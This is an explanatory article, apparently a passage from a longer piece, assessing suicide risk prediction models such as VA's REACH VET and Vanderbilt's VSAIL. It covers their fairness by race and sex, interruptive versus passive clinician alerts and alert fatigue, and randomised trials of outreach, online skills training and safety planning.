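| White | 373 |
| Black | 176 |
| Neither White nor Black | 407 |

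Flags on Black patients were right about twice as often as flags on White patients. If a hospital uses one threshold for everybody, this may mean that a Black patient just below the threshold gets no help despite being at higher risk than a White patient just above it. Some of the gap comes from the base rate, since attempts were about a third more common among the Black patients in the study. That difference alone would make flags on Black patients right about 1.35 times as often, but the observed ratio was 2.1.

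All these figures come from 85 people who attempted suicide, of whom 18 were Black and three were neither White nor Black. The difference between men and women could easily be due to chance, and the figure of 407 is close to meaningless.

*Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* had the same difficulty. Its models were less sensitive for Black and Hispanic patients, and in some tests caught no attempts by Black patients. But the primary care test data included only one Black patient who had attempted suicide, so sensitivity there could only be 0% or 100%. The study also compared how often the models flagged each group, and most of the ratios fell below the four-fifths minimum in a common rule of thumb. That rule suits this purpose poorly, because if one group has twice the risk of another, an accurate model should flag the higher-risk group more often.

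Some models show no such gap. *Machine Learning Model for Predicting Suicide Risks*, a study of patients with post-traumatic stress disorder who were taking opioids, found similar error rates and calibration for Black and White patients. One model's results therefore don't show whether another model is fair.

PPV depends on the base rate, so if a flag has the same sensitivity and specificity in two groups with different base rates, its PPV must differ between them. A health system that wants a "fair" model therefore has to decide which of these measures to make equal.

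### REACH VET and women

In March 2024 the nonprofit Disabled American Veterans warned that REACH VET used male veterans as its baseline and left out military sexual trauma (sexual assault or harassment during service). The Fuller Project then found that the model gave more weight to being a white man than to factors that mainly affect women. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* reports that the variables included "divorced and male" and "widowed and male" but nothing similar for women.

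VA rejected the charge. In Nextgov/FCW's *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women* (2024), an official agreed that being male raises the score but said the model prioritises only the people at highest risk. The official added that VA had tested the model to make sure it estimated risk fairly across the main demographic groups.

The first half of this defence is reasonable. Men die by suicide more often than women, so an accurate model will give men higher scores on average and list more men than women. The model would be biased if women died more often than their scores predict while men did not. VA's statement included no figures on that. Ranking patients doesn't remove the problem, either, because if the model underestimated only women's risk by half, women would drop off the list.

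The way VA's researchers built the model makes such an error plausible. They cut 381 variables to 61 with a method that penalises each extra variable and keeps those that most improve prediction across all patients. Most VHA patients are men, so a factor that matters mainly for women can improve overall prediction very little, even if it matters a lot for the women it affects.

Poor recording makes this worse. One in three women veterans and one in 50 men have told a VA clinician about military sexual trauma, but anonymous surveys suggest the true share of women may be over two in three. Naomi Mathis of Disabled American Veterans objected to VA calling the trauma statistically insignificant when so many cases go unreported. Her objection has merit because people with unrecorded trauma are counted in the comparison group, which makes the trauma look less harmful than it is.

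There is good evidence linking the trauma to later suicide attempts in both sexes. I.M. Matters (2025) describes a study of about five million VA patients aged 50 or over. By age 90, an estimated 18.7% of the men with a record of this trauma had attempted suicide, compared with 6.3% of other men. Among women the figures were 8.7% and 2.9%. Because so many of the patients were men, the study's percentages imply that more men than women screened positive for the trauma, roughly 62,000 compared with 48,000. Leaving the trauma out of the model may therefore have disadvantaged men as well. But the original model already counted past attempts and diagnoses such as depression, which may carry much of the same information. Finding out what the trauma adds would require refitting the model with it.

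VA refit the model, and REACH VET 2.0, in use since June 2025, includes the trauma as a predictor. VA had also considered pregnancy, endometriosis and other conditions that affect women. The developers combined several algorithms and used data from 2016 to 2019. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's summary of the 2026 paper in *BMJ Mental Health*, the new model finds more cases, concentrates risk more strongly and performs equitably across demographic groups. The summary gives no figures for these gains and doesn't define "equitably", so it doesn't settle the argument about women.

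The new model also leaves out race, so if two racial groups have different suicide rates and the remaining predictors don't fully explain the difference, it will overestimate risk in one group and underestimate it in the other. VA may have good reasons to accept that, but it should still check calibration by race. The data also predate the model's first use by more than five years, and both the patients and their care have changed since then.

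### Retraining for veterans involved with the courts

A health system could also train a separate model for each high-risk group. In *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*, Meerwijk, Finlay and Harris (2025) tried this for veterans in contact with the courts, jails or prisons by retraining the older model. They used five months of data from 2021. Each month included about 42,500 of these veterans, of whom about 176 attempted or died by suicide.

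The researchers first refitted the model on all VHA patients to predict attempts and deaths together. Among veterans involved with the courts, this version had a PPV of 11.7% and missed 55.1% of cases. They then fitted a model to this group alone and had it flag the same number of people, about 672 a month. The PPV rose to 12.4% and the share of cases missed fell to 52.7%. The second model found four or five more people each month, a difference that was not statistically significant. Adding predictors that clinicians had suggested, such as family discord and severe pain, made the results slightly worse.

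Even this small gain may not be real. Meerwijk and colleagues tested each model on the data they had used to fit it, which makes any model look better than it is. They argue that the comparison is fair because they treated all the models alike. But this bias is larger in small samples, and the specialised model had about 176 events for some 60 predictors, while the general one had about 2,700 events. Overfitting alone could plausibly account for four or five extra cases. The contrast with the Navy is not surprising, since these veterans were part of the population used to fit the general model.

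### Before and after a score goes live

A hospital that wants to use someone else's risk model should first run it silently on its own patients, department by department, and recalibrate it if the probabilities are off. This is slow because hospitals record few suicide attempts. Even Vanderbilt, a major medical center, recorded attempts by only 85 people in ten months. A small hospital would need years to collect as many, or would have to pool its data with similar hospitals. Checks by sex and race need even more events, and should report the number of events in each group so that readers can tell a real gap from chance.

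The hospital will need to recalibrate again when it replaces the model or when its patients change, for example after it opens a psychiatric ward. A 3% threshold chosen for the old model's scores may flag a very different number of people with the new model. The same is true of a classifier that an AI company runs on its users' chats.

Recalibration becomes harder once staff act on the scores. Suppose that calling flagged patients halves their suicide attempts. Recalibrating on the new outcomes would lower those patients' scores, some would drop below the threshold, and staff would stop calling people whom the calls were protecting. Walsh and colleagues propose adding patients' preventive care to the model's inputs, which requires the hospital to record who got a call or a safety plan as carefully as it records who got a flag.

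## What do clinicians do when an alert appears?

A risk score can help a patient only if a clinician sees and acts on it. Hospitals usually show scores through interruptive or passive alerts. An interruptive alert is a pop-up that the clinician must answer or dismiss before continuing. A passive alert is an icon or a line of text in the record, which is easy to overlook.

After testing VSAIL silently, Walsh and colleagues compared the two in a randomised trial at three Vanderbilt neurology clinics. Some neurology patients, such as people with Huntington's disease, are at higher risk of suicide, and the clinics didn't require staff to screen everyone.

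### A pop-up against an icon

From August 2022 to February 2023, the model scored patients as they checked in for 7,732 visits. In 596 of those visits (about one in 13), involving 561 patients, it estimated the risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days at 2% or more. The record system randomly assigned each flagged visit to one of two displays. Both showed "elevated suicide risk score" in a panel that summarises the patient's details. In one group, a window also popped up where the clinician could choose to assess the patient's risk. In the other, the clinician saw that window only by hovering over an icon.

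| | Pop-up and icon | Icon alone |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician chose to assess risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Clinician did not choose to | 168 (58%) | 295 (96%) |
| Assessment found in the notes | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

Clinicians were nearly 11 times as likely to choose an assessment when the window popped up. Walsh and colleagues call this an 18-fold difference in rates, but 18 is the odds ratio, (121/168)/(12/295), which is larger than the ratio of the rates when an outcome is common. The effect is large by either measure, but clinicians still did not choose an assessment after more than half of the pop-ups.

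Two researchers then read the notes from every flagged visit. They found a written assessment for only 63 of the 121 pop-up visits where the clinician had chosen to do one. In the other 58, the clinician may have skipped the assessment or asked the questions and written nothing down. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *AI tested for alerting clinicians of suicide risk at three VUMC clinics* (2025) reports that doctors conducted assessments in connection with 42% of the alerts, but that is the share of alerts where the clinician clicked to say they would do one. The researchers found a written assessment for 22%.

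### What the trial could not show

Every group in the trial received an alert, so the trial only compares the pop-up with the icon. For a rough comparison with no alert, Walsh and colleagues searched the notes of 832 visits by patients with similar scores a year earlier, before either alert existed, and found assessments in 64 of them (8%). The pop-up group's rate of 22% was nearly three times as high, while the icon group's was 4%, about half the earlier rate.

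The way the researchers counted may explain the drop, since it is hard to see why an icon would put clinicians off asking about suicide. They counted written assessments only from visits where the clinician had used the alert to choose one. If some clinicians asked about suicide without touching the icon, the trial's figures may leave them out, while the earlier year's count would include them. In that case the pop-up's gain over ordinary care is also uncertain. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* describes a trial that includes the missing comparison with usual care. It tests a different risk model in the behavioural health clinics of three large health systems, and its main outcome is suicide attempts.

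The Vanderbilt trial was far too small to show whether the pop-up affected suicide attempts. The records contain no attempts or suicidal thoughts in either group in the 30 days after a flagged visit. The patients' scores averaged a little over 3%, which would mean about 19 attempts if the scores were true probabilities. With the correction from the silent test, the expected number is about one, so a count of zero is unsurprising whether or not the pop-up helped.

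The trial also took place at a single medical center, with 71 clinicians, where conditions favoured the alerts. Neurologists had helped design them, and the researchers had advertised the trial in seminars and emails. Each clinician also saw only about four pop-ups in six months, hardly enough to get tired of them.

### Why clinicians ignore alerts

Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore alerts after seeing many that needed no action. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for it. One is cognitive overload, in which clinicians get more alerts than they have time to sort and miss the useful ones among the useless. The other is desensitisation, in which an alert works when it is new but loses its effect as clinicians get used to it. Fewer alerts would address overload, while desensitisation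 calls for alerts that clinicians aren't yet used to.

The data came from 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York City. The typical clinician received about 4,200 reminders a year for recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening, and accepted 19% of them. Clinicians also each received nearly 1,000 drug safety alerts a year and accepted fewer than 1% of them.

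The results fit overload better. For each additional reminder per visit, a clinician's chance of accepting any given reminder fell by 30%. If that effect compounds, as it does in the statistical model, three more reminders per visit would take a clinician from accepting 20% of them to about 7%. Clinicians also accepted fewer reminders when a larger share were repeats, and more than a quarter of all reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of patients they saw made no difference. Responses to the six new reminders that Ancker and colleagues could follow did not fade over time, although they cite another study in which responses to an alert about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

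These are comparisons between clinicians, and those who get more reminders may differ in other ways. Ancker and colleagues adjusted for how many conditions the patients had, but a randomised test would be more convincing.

Reviews of drug alerts find high override rates almost everywhere. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled studies of drug interaction warnings and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of the warnings. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55% to 96%.

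Overriding an alert is not always a mistake. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3% to over 90%. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, which doctors overrode 742 times out of 1,243. In 650 of those cases, the reason they selected was that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Some surely selected it because it was the quickest option to click, but others were justified in delaying a decision.

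Researchers rarely separate the two. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found that only one of 22 systematic reviews defined alert fatigue in a measurable way, and it used the number of alerts. They propose a better test, which is a lasting fall from an earlier baseline in how often clinicians respond appropriately. By that standard, most published override rates, including the 79.8%, show that clinicians reject most alerts but don't show fatigue. Nobody has worked out the reasons for the rejections.

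### Does this apply to a suicide alert?

An 80% override rate for drug warnings is a poor guide to how clinicians will respond to an alert that appears a few times a year and concerns a patient's life. More selective alerts can have much lower override rates. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that clinicians overrode 37% of warnings that appeared only if a genetic test showed that the patient breaks down certain painkillers slowly. The yearly rate stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024.

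Nearly all of those overrides, 845 of 882, were for patients who had taken such painkillers before. Clinicians overrode the warning 60% of the time for these patients and 4% for everyone else. Presumably they thought they already knew how these patients would do on the drugs. Clinicians could respond the same way to a suicide alert about a patient whose history they know well, as they do for many of the veterans on REACH VET's lists.

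Keeping alerts rare protects clinicians from overload, but they can still learn that an alert is usually wrong. In the silent test, one in 271 of VSAIL's highest-risk predictions preceded a suicide attempt. If every flagged visit in the neurology trial had triggered a pop-up, the average clinician would have seen about 17 a year and, at that rate of one in 271, would have worked for 16 years before seeing one that preceded an attempt. Clinicians who ask patients about suicidal thoughts may find them more often than that, which would give them some reason to trust the alert. But most of the 40 comments clinicians typed into the trial's alerts only recorded whether they had screened the patient or that the screen was negative.

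A suicide alert also appears among many other alerts, and it can be badly designed. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a pop-up meant to prompt nurses to request a suicide assessment for inpatients. It was triggered by diagnoses such as depression on the patient's long-term problem list instead of the reason for admission, and nurses could not act on it from the pop-up window. Dismissing such an alert is sensible, but nurses who get used to doing so may also dismiss better ones.

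There is little direct evidence on alert fatigue from suicide alerts. *Machine Learning Models for Predicting Mental Health Crises in Adolescents*, a 2025 review, found no study that examined how many alerts its model would produce or how staff would cope with them.

### A short list and a named person

VA's REACH VET programme, by contrast, does not depend on a busy clinician noticing something during a visit. Its 0.1% cut-off sets the workload in advance at roughly 45 names per facility each month. The programme's dashboard, described in the *Proceedings of the 4th Biennial Conference* of an implementation research society, lets managers see whether the facility's coordinator and each veteran's clinician have completed their tasks.

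McCarthy gives the completion rates at three points:

| | March 2017 | December 2018 | September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator acknowledged the name | 87% | 98% | 100% |
| Clinician acknowledged it | 51% | 91% | 99% |
| Clinician reviewed the care | 46% | 88% | 99% |
| Staff tried to contact the veteran | 43% | 86% | 99% |
| Share of those attempts that succeeded | 74% | 71% | 89% |

The share of listed veterans whom staff reached rose from about 32% to 61% and then 88% (the product of the last two rows). The last figure is about twice the rate at Vanderbilt, where clinicians chose to assess the patient after 42% of pop-ups, but VA took more than four years to reach it. In the first months, with the list and the coordinators already in place, more than half of the veterans got no call. The VA figures come from forms that staff fill in, which can record that a clinician reviewed someone's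 care but not how carefully.

VA gave extra help to facilities that were behind. *Learning health systems* describes it as continuing, individual advice to front-line staff on fitting the programme into their routines, on top of the memos, web training and written materials that every site received. Landes (2024) compared the six months before and after this help began at 23 facilities that had missed their targets. Completion of all four tasks changed significantly over time, but the help had a significant effect only on attempts to contact veterans. Staff completed that task least often nationally in 2017, and it matters most to the patient. The study had no comparison group of lagging facilities without the help, so some of the gain may have had other causes.

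In VA's suicide screening programme, a reminder in the record prompts VHA staff to screen each patient yearly. According to MDedge, the national screening rate was still below 60% in 2023. When a patient screened positive, staff completed the follow-up evaluation the same day 82% of the time. The same workforce was thus much more reliable when the prompt was rarer and more clearly needed. In 2024 VHA began including the evaluation figures in its leaders' performance plans, which brings screening closer to how it runs REACH VET. The Center Square's *VA suicide screening doubles after watchdog found mass failures* (2026) reports a large increase in screening since then.

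### How often to interrupt

At Vanderbilt, clinicians nearly always ignored the alert when it was only an icon, which was easy to ignore. A pop-up got more of their attention, but it drew that attention away from whatever else they were doing. It took about five and a half pop-ups to produce one more written assessment than the icon alone would have, which is a modest burden at four pop-ups per clinician in six months. If a hospital lowered the threshold to catch more of the patients who go on to attempt suicide, clinicians would see more pop-ups. If Ancker and colleagues are right, they would then become less likely to accept any of them, including reminders about vaccines and cancer screening, so other patients' care would suffer too. People who review a chatbot's alerts also have limited attention, and *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* reports 284 alerts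 from 172 users in 30 days.

A hospital might be able to use something between the two displays. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* is the protocol for an opioid overdose trial that puts a passive flag in the same part of the record as Vanderbilt's icon. Some clinicians get only the flag, while others can also get prompts to make an active choice about the patient's care or to justify their decision. These prompts interrupt clinicians when they are making a decision rather than whenever a flagged patient arrives.

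VA's list avoids interrupting visits, but it needs paid coordinators and managers who check the dashboard. It also gives up the main advantage of a pop-up, that the patient is already there to answer questions. VHA staff have to reach the veteran first, and even in September 2021 about one in nine attempts to do so failed.

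## Does acting on a flag prevent attempts and deaths?

By 2021, VHA staff were reaching nearly nine in ten veterans on REACH VET's lists. It is hard to tell whether that helped, because most people are added to a list like this when they are at their worst, and many would have improved anyway.

Suppose a hospital flags everyone it treats for self-harm and then does nothing. All of these patients harmed themselves in the year before the flag, and about 16% will return after harming themselves again in the year after it. The rate falls from 100% to 16% without the flag having any effect. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. People selected for an extreme value tend to have a less extreme one the next time, because part of what made the first value extreme was temporary.

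REACH VET has a milder form of the problem, since its model counts recent attempts and emergency visits. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) measured the effect in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* by running the model on records from March 2014 to December 2015, before the programme existed, to find the veterans it would have listed. The share with a documented suicide attempt was 7 percentage points lower in the six months after they would have been listed than in the six months before. Once the programme was running, the share fell by 10 points, all of which a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute to REACH VET.

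### The triple-difference design

To account for this natural recovery, McCarthy and colleagues compared four groups totalling 173,313 people. Two groups were in the top 0.1% of risk at their facility, one in 2014–2015 and one from March 2017 to December 2018. The other two came from the same periods but were in the next 0.2%, just below the cut-off. The table shows how the share of each group with a documented attempt changed from the six months before entry to the six months after.

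| | Top 0.1% | Next 0.2% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2018, with REACH VET | −10 points | −4 points | −6 points |
| 2014–2015, before REACH VET | −7 points | −3 points | −4 points |

Subtracting across a row removes anything that affected both tiers alike, such as a general improvement in VHA care. Subtracting the lower row from the upper one then removes the extra recovery expected among the very highest scorers. The triple difference is therefore −6 − (−4) = −2 points.

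The lower tier excluded anyone who reached the top 0.1% within the following six months, which makes its recovery look better than it was. But the researchers applied that rule in both periods, so the error should largely cancel out.

The next table gives their results, adjusted for age and sex. The outcomes in the last two rows were measured only after entry, so those rows compare the tiers and periods without a "before" figure.

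| Outcome over six months | Estimate (95% confidence interval) | Per 100 flagged veterans |
|---|---|---|
| Completed outpatient appointments | +0.31 (0.06 to 0.55) | 31 more |
| Psychiatric admissions | −0.08 (−0.10 to −0.05) | 8 fewer |
| Days with an emergency visit | −0.03 (−0.06 to −0.01) | 3 fewer |
| Any documented suicide attempt | −0.05 (−0.06 to −0.03) | 5 fewer people |
| New safety plan, if none in two years | +0.08 (0.06 to 0.10) | 8 more people |
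| Death by suicide | +0.0007 (−0.0006 to 0.0019) | no detectable change |

Most of these changes are small. Only 16.8% of flagged veterans who lacked a recent safety plan got one within six months under the programme, compared with 12.8% before it began.

### How far to trust the fall in attempts

The estimate of −0.05 is a difference in probability. In its summary, *Study Shows REACH VET Program Effective for Veterans at High Risk*, the US National Institute of Mental Health called it a 5% reduction in documented attempts, which most readers would take as a relative change. If 20 in 100 veterans would otherwise have attempted suicide, a 5% relative reduction would lower that number to 19, while a reduction of five percentage points would lower it to 15.

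The unadjusted estimate is only −0.02, or two percentage points. Adjusting for age and sex more than doubles it, which is odd because neither changes much over a year. McCarthy and colleagues fitted a non-linear model and converted its output back into probabilities, which may explain much of the gap. The unadjusted estimate is safer because it follows directly from the group averages.

Both estimates depend on the assumption of parallel trends. In the ordinary two-group comparison, this means that both tiers would have changed by the same amount without the programme. The researchers checked this on the two years before veterans entered the groups, and it failed for every outcome except those about appointments, so they added the third subtraction. Statistically significant trends still remained for the same outcomes. The researchers describe them as close to zero, and in a study this large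 even a trivial trend can be statistically significant. But an effect of two points is also small, so a small remaining trend could account for a good part of it.

A change in record-keeping could produce the same result. If VHA staff recorded 40% more attempts in the later period, in both tiers, before and after entry, the earlier falls of 7 and 3 points would become about 10 and 4 points. Those are the falls in the table, and they would appear even if REACH VET had no effect. McCarthy and colleagues note that bias could also run the other way, because staff who pay closer attention to a veteran may hear about more attempts, which would hide some of a real benefit. They also call for more study of how VHA sites record attempts. The gain in appointments is fairly convincing, but the fall in attempts could be real or an artifact of the data.

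### No detectable effect on deaths

With the programme running, 84 of 30,288 flagged veterans (0.28%) died by suicide within six months, compared with 92 of 36,602 (0.25%) in the earlier period. McCarthy and colleagues found no significant effect, but they would have needed about 430,000 observations to detect a 10% reduction, nearly three times as many as they had.

Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, extended the analysis to veterans flagged up to June 2021 and followed some of them for two years. They used hazard ratios, which compare death rates over time. In 2014–2015, veterans in the top 0.1% died by suicide within 12 months at 1.34 times the rate of the tier below. Under REACH VET, the ratio was 1.68. Dividing 1.68 by 1.34 gives 1.25, whereas a result below 1 would have favoured the programme.

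| Follow-up | Suicide deaths, all groups | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 566 | 1.18 (0.83 to 1.69) |
| 12 months | 841 | 1.25 (0.94 to 1.67) |
| 24 months | 904 | 0.92 (0.68 to 1.24) |

None of these ratios differs significantly from 1, and neither do the ratios for deaths from any cause or from external causes such as accidents. The 12-month result is compatible with at most a small benefit, because the favourable end of its interval is a 6% fall. The 24-month result is compatible with a fall of nearly a third. Dent and colleagues estimate that detecting a 10% difference over 12 months would require about 1.4 million patients, more than five times as many as they had.

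Poor delivery in the first months doesn't fully explain the result, since staff were reaching far more veterans by the end of the longer study. Dent and colleagues suggest that the programme may be less suited to people who die by suicide, who are older, more often male and in worse physical health than those who survive attempts. Sex can't explain much here, because about 93% of the veterans in the earlier evaluation were men, so if REACH VET did reduce attempts, most of the people it helped were men. A simpler possibility is that it had little or no effect on attempts.

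In their simulation, Ross and colleagues assumed that a given fall in attempts brings an equal fall in deaths. The REACH VET evaluations do not support this assumption, but they are too imprecise to refute it.

### A randomised test of outreach

A randomised trial avoids most of these difficulties, because chance decides who gets the extra help and regression to the mean affects every group equally. *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (Simon, Shortreed and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial at four US health systems. Software identified adult outpatients who had reported, on the ninth item of the PHQ-9, thoughts of death or self-harm on more than half of the past 14 days. It then randomly assigned 18,882 of them to usual care, an offer of care management or an offer of online skills training. Patients in the usual-care group never heard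 about the trial.

The other patients got an online portal message that expressed concern and described the service. A reminder followed after three days, and staff repeated the invitation four and eight weeks later if the patient hadn't answered (Simon and Shortreed, 2021, *Population-based outreach to prevent suicidal behavior among outpatients reporting frequent suicidal ideation*). In care management, a care manager regularly asked patients the Columbia scale questions, recommended follow-up based on their answers and informed their clinicians. Most of this took place by online message.

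Skills training consisted of short videos on four skills from dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), a treatment that normally combines individual and group sessions. The skills were mindfulness, mindfulness of current emotion, opposite action (doing the reverse of what an emotion urges) and paced breathing. A coach sent messages encouraging patients to practise. Both programmes lasted up to a year.

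| | Usual care | Care management | Skills training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 6,187 | 6,230 | 6,227 |
| Harmed themselves within 18 months | 162 (3.1%) | 172 (3.3%) | 206 (3.9%) |
| Hazard ratio (97.5% confidence interval) | – | 1.07 (0.84 to 1.37) | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.64) |
| Ever took part | – | 31% | 39% |
| Took part beyond three months | – | 26% | 12% |
| Took part beyond nine months | – | 17% | 2% |

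The percentages for self-harm allow for patients who left their health plan early. They include 45 deaths, too few to compare between groups.

Care management did not reduce self-harm. The Mental Elf's *Low intensity treatments for self-harm or suicidal behaviour* describes how the health systems already used questionnaires, risk assessments and safety plans for high-risk patients. The trial therefore shows what the programmes added to fairly good care, and provides little evidence about what they would do for patients who get none.

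The result for skills training was worse. For every 1,000 people offered it, about eight more harmed themselves than under usual care.

### Why might skills training have done harm?

Chance is one possible explanation for the excess, since the confidence interval only just excludes no difference. Another is that patients in touch with a coach might be more willing to seek treatment after hurting themselves, or to admit that an injury was deliberate, so more of their self-harm would be recorded. Simon and Shortreed describe two checks on this second explanation, both planned in advance. For self-harm that led to hospital admission or death, which would be recorded anyway, the excess was 34%, slightly larger than before. It should have shrunk if recording were the whole explanation. When the researchers also counted suspicious injuries that the notes did not confirm as self-harm, the excess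 fell to 17%, so greater openness may explain some of it. Neither figure was statistically significant on its own.

In a passage that the Mental Elf quotes, the researchers suggest that some patients may have been dissatisfied with the programme's limited service and lost hope. Of the 2,416 people who began skills training, 1,649 stopped within three months, compared with 315 of the 1,927 who began care management. The NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022) reports that in both programmes the people who started and soon stopped had the highest risk of self-harm, while those who refused the offer outright had the lowest.

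This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because patients chose whether to start and when to stop. Someone whose crisis is getting worse may be more likely to try a programme and less able to continue, in which case stopping would be a sign of risk rather than a cause.

The same kind of selection distorted the trial's safety monitoring. An ethics board had barred interim checks from using the outcomes of patients who actively refused an offer. This removed the lowest-risk patients from the two programme groups but not from usual care, so the programmes looked more dangerous than they were. At the last check, in 2019, the result crossed the warning threshold. When programmers added back the patients who had refused, it fell below the threshold and the trial continued.

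The content may also have been too thin. Earlier trials of DBT gave full individual and group therapy to a few hundred volunteers, whereas this one gave four skills and some messages to thousands of people who had not asked for them. Simon and Shortreed wonder whether they skipped a step between the two. The Mental Elf likens taking four skills out of a full therapy to taking a few questions out of a questionnaire and expecting them to work as well alone. In an editorial quoted in Psychiatric News Alert's *Two Low-Intensity Outreach Programs Fail to Reduce Self-Harm Risk, Study Finds* (2022), Barbara Stanley and Lisa Dixon say they think the method of delivery may have failed rather than the therapy.

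Simon told the NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory that a team needs feedback to know how a patient is reacting to its messages, and that it should stop contacting anyone who finds them unhelpful. Anyone designing an app or chatbot that offers breathing exercises to people in despair should take this trial seriously, because few large trials have tested anything so similar.

### Safety planning with follow-up

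The evidence is better for safety planning when a clinician makes the plan with the patient and then keeps in touch. *Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention* (Weinstock, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 800 people in two US jails who had attempted suicide or had suicidal thoughts with some intent in the past month. One group made a safety plan in jail with a clinician, who aimed to phone them at least four times after their release, though participants averaged between two and three calls. Both groups also received a year of monitoring and emergency referral.

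The researchers followed the 655 people who were released and counted suicide events, meaning attempts, other suicidal behaviour such as preparations, and related hospital stays. The safety planning group had 1.82 events per person per year and the other group had 3.11, a reduction of 42% (95% confidence interval 22% to 55%).

That average hides an important detail:

| Suicide events in the year after release | Standard care | Safety plan and calls |
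|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 45.3% |
| One | 18.8% | 20.5% |
| Two to nine | 25.9% | 30.7% |
| Ten or more | 8.6% | 3.5% |

Safety planning reduced suicide events by 42% in the trial, mostly because fewer people had very many events (12 instead of 27). This is a worthwhile benefit, and it held when the researchers capped the highest counts. But safety planning did not increase the share of people who got through the year without an event, or delay the first event, so the 42% figure doesn't mean that 42% fewer people were in crisis. Only three deaths were recorded as suicides, so the trial can't show whether the plans saved lives.

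Other studies report effects of similar size. Stanley and Gregory Brown, who developed safety planning, tested it in combination with follow-up calls among veterans leaving emergency departments. According to *Exploring the experiences of mental health professionals*, patients who got the plan and calls were half as likely to show suicidal behaviour over six months and more than twice as likely to engage with mental health services. The study compared cohorts, although some later papers call it a randomised trial. *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* cites a randomised trial across eight emergency departments in which universal screening and more safety planning cut suicides and suicide-related visits by 43%. It also cites a meta-analysis in adults that found a relative risk of 0.57 for suicidal behaviour, also a 43% reduction.

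The meta-analysis is less solid than its result suggests, because it pooled only six studies, four of them at high risk of bias. Allan House, a psychiatrist at the University of Leeds, called the meta-analysis's conclusion that safety planning works "too sanguine" in a letter, *Safety planning-type interventions for suicide prevention* (House, 2022).

Some programmes have shown no clear effect. *The effect of the SAFE intervention on post-discharge suicidal behavior* compared patients who left a Danish psychiatric hospital offering extra support after discharge with matched patients from other hospitals. The odds of an attempt within six months were 10% higher with the programme, but the difference could easily be due to chance (odds ratio 1.10, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.35).

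There is even less evidence on deaths. *Is the Veterans Affairs Suicide Prevention in Emergency Department Intervention* (Dams, Kinnard and colleagues, 2025) found that safety planning in VA emergency departments was associated with 26% lower odds of dying from any cause within a year. It did not examine suicide separately. Such a large difference is probably partly due to which patients made a plan. For comparison, suicide accounted for 84 of 675 deaths in six months among the veterans flagged by REACH VET, so preventing every suicide would have reduced deaths by only about 12%. *Strategies to prevent death by suicide* (Links Medicus, 2017) summarises a meta-analysis of trials that found a significant reduction in suicide deaths for only one strategy, the World Health Organization's brief intervention and contact programme for people who have attempted suicide.

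Most of the successful programmes began with people in a recent crisis and paired a conversation with later contact. REACH VET's calls go to people selected by a model, many already well known to staff, and usually don't lead to a new safety plan. VHA separately offers safety plans to veterans who disclose recent suicidal thoughts or behaviour at screening. *National rollout of a brief suicide prevention program for veterans* (Dolan, 2026) covers 86,913 of these veterans. Staff offered a plan to 69% of them, and 44% completed a new one within 30 days. Where VA policy required a plan, for example after discharge from an emergency department, the figure was 98%. The researchers did not measure how good the plans were or whether they prevented attempts or deaths.

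### Should risk decide who gets care?

In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England, tells clinicians not to use risk tools to predict suicide or repeated self-harm. The University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment* explains that clinicians should not use these tools to decide whom to treat or discharge either. NICE also tells them not to sort patients into low, medium and high risk for these purposes. Clinicians should instead ask what each person needs and how to keep them safe.

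NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* (2025) extends this approach to all mental health practitioners. It calls risk prediction unreliable because suicidal thoughts can change quickly, and asks clinicians to work out with each patient what is driving the danger and what could reduce it. NB Medical, which trains family doctors, reports that the guidance describes fixed risk categories as "unacceptable" and cites a "low-risk paradox", in which 80% of people who die by suicide while in contact with mental health services had been judged low risk at their last contact.

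The paradox is a good reason not to send someone home because of a low rating, but the ratings may still be informative, depending on how many patients receive each one. The ratings would be useless if 80% of all patients were rated low risk, but if 95% were, the remaining patients would be dying at nearly five times the rate of the low-risk group. In an extreme example, the original REACH VET model missed nearly all deaths but still identified patients at much higher risk than the rest.

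The VA argues for targeting first because the alternatives are weak. McCarthy explains that by 2013 VHA already had suicide prevention coordinators, a crisis line and chart flags, but its risk assessments still relied mostly on clinicians' judgement, and single risk factors gave clinicians little information. A model could find people whom staff had overlooked. The VA also says REACH VET adds to ordinary care, and Meerwijk and colleagues describe it as one of several suicide prevention efforts. A veteran who isn't on its list can still be screened, see a clinician and make a safety plan.

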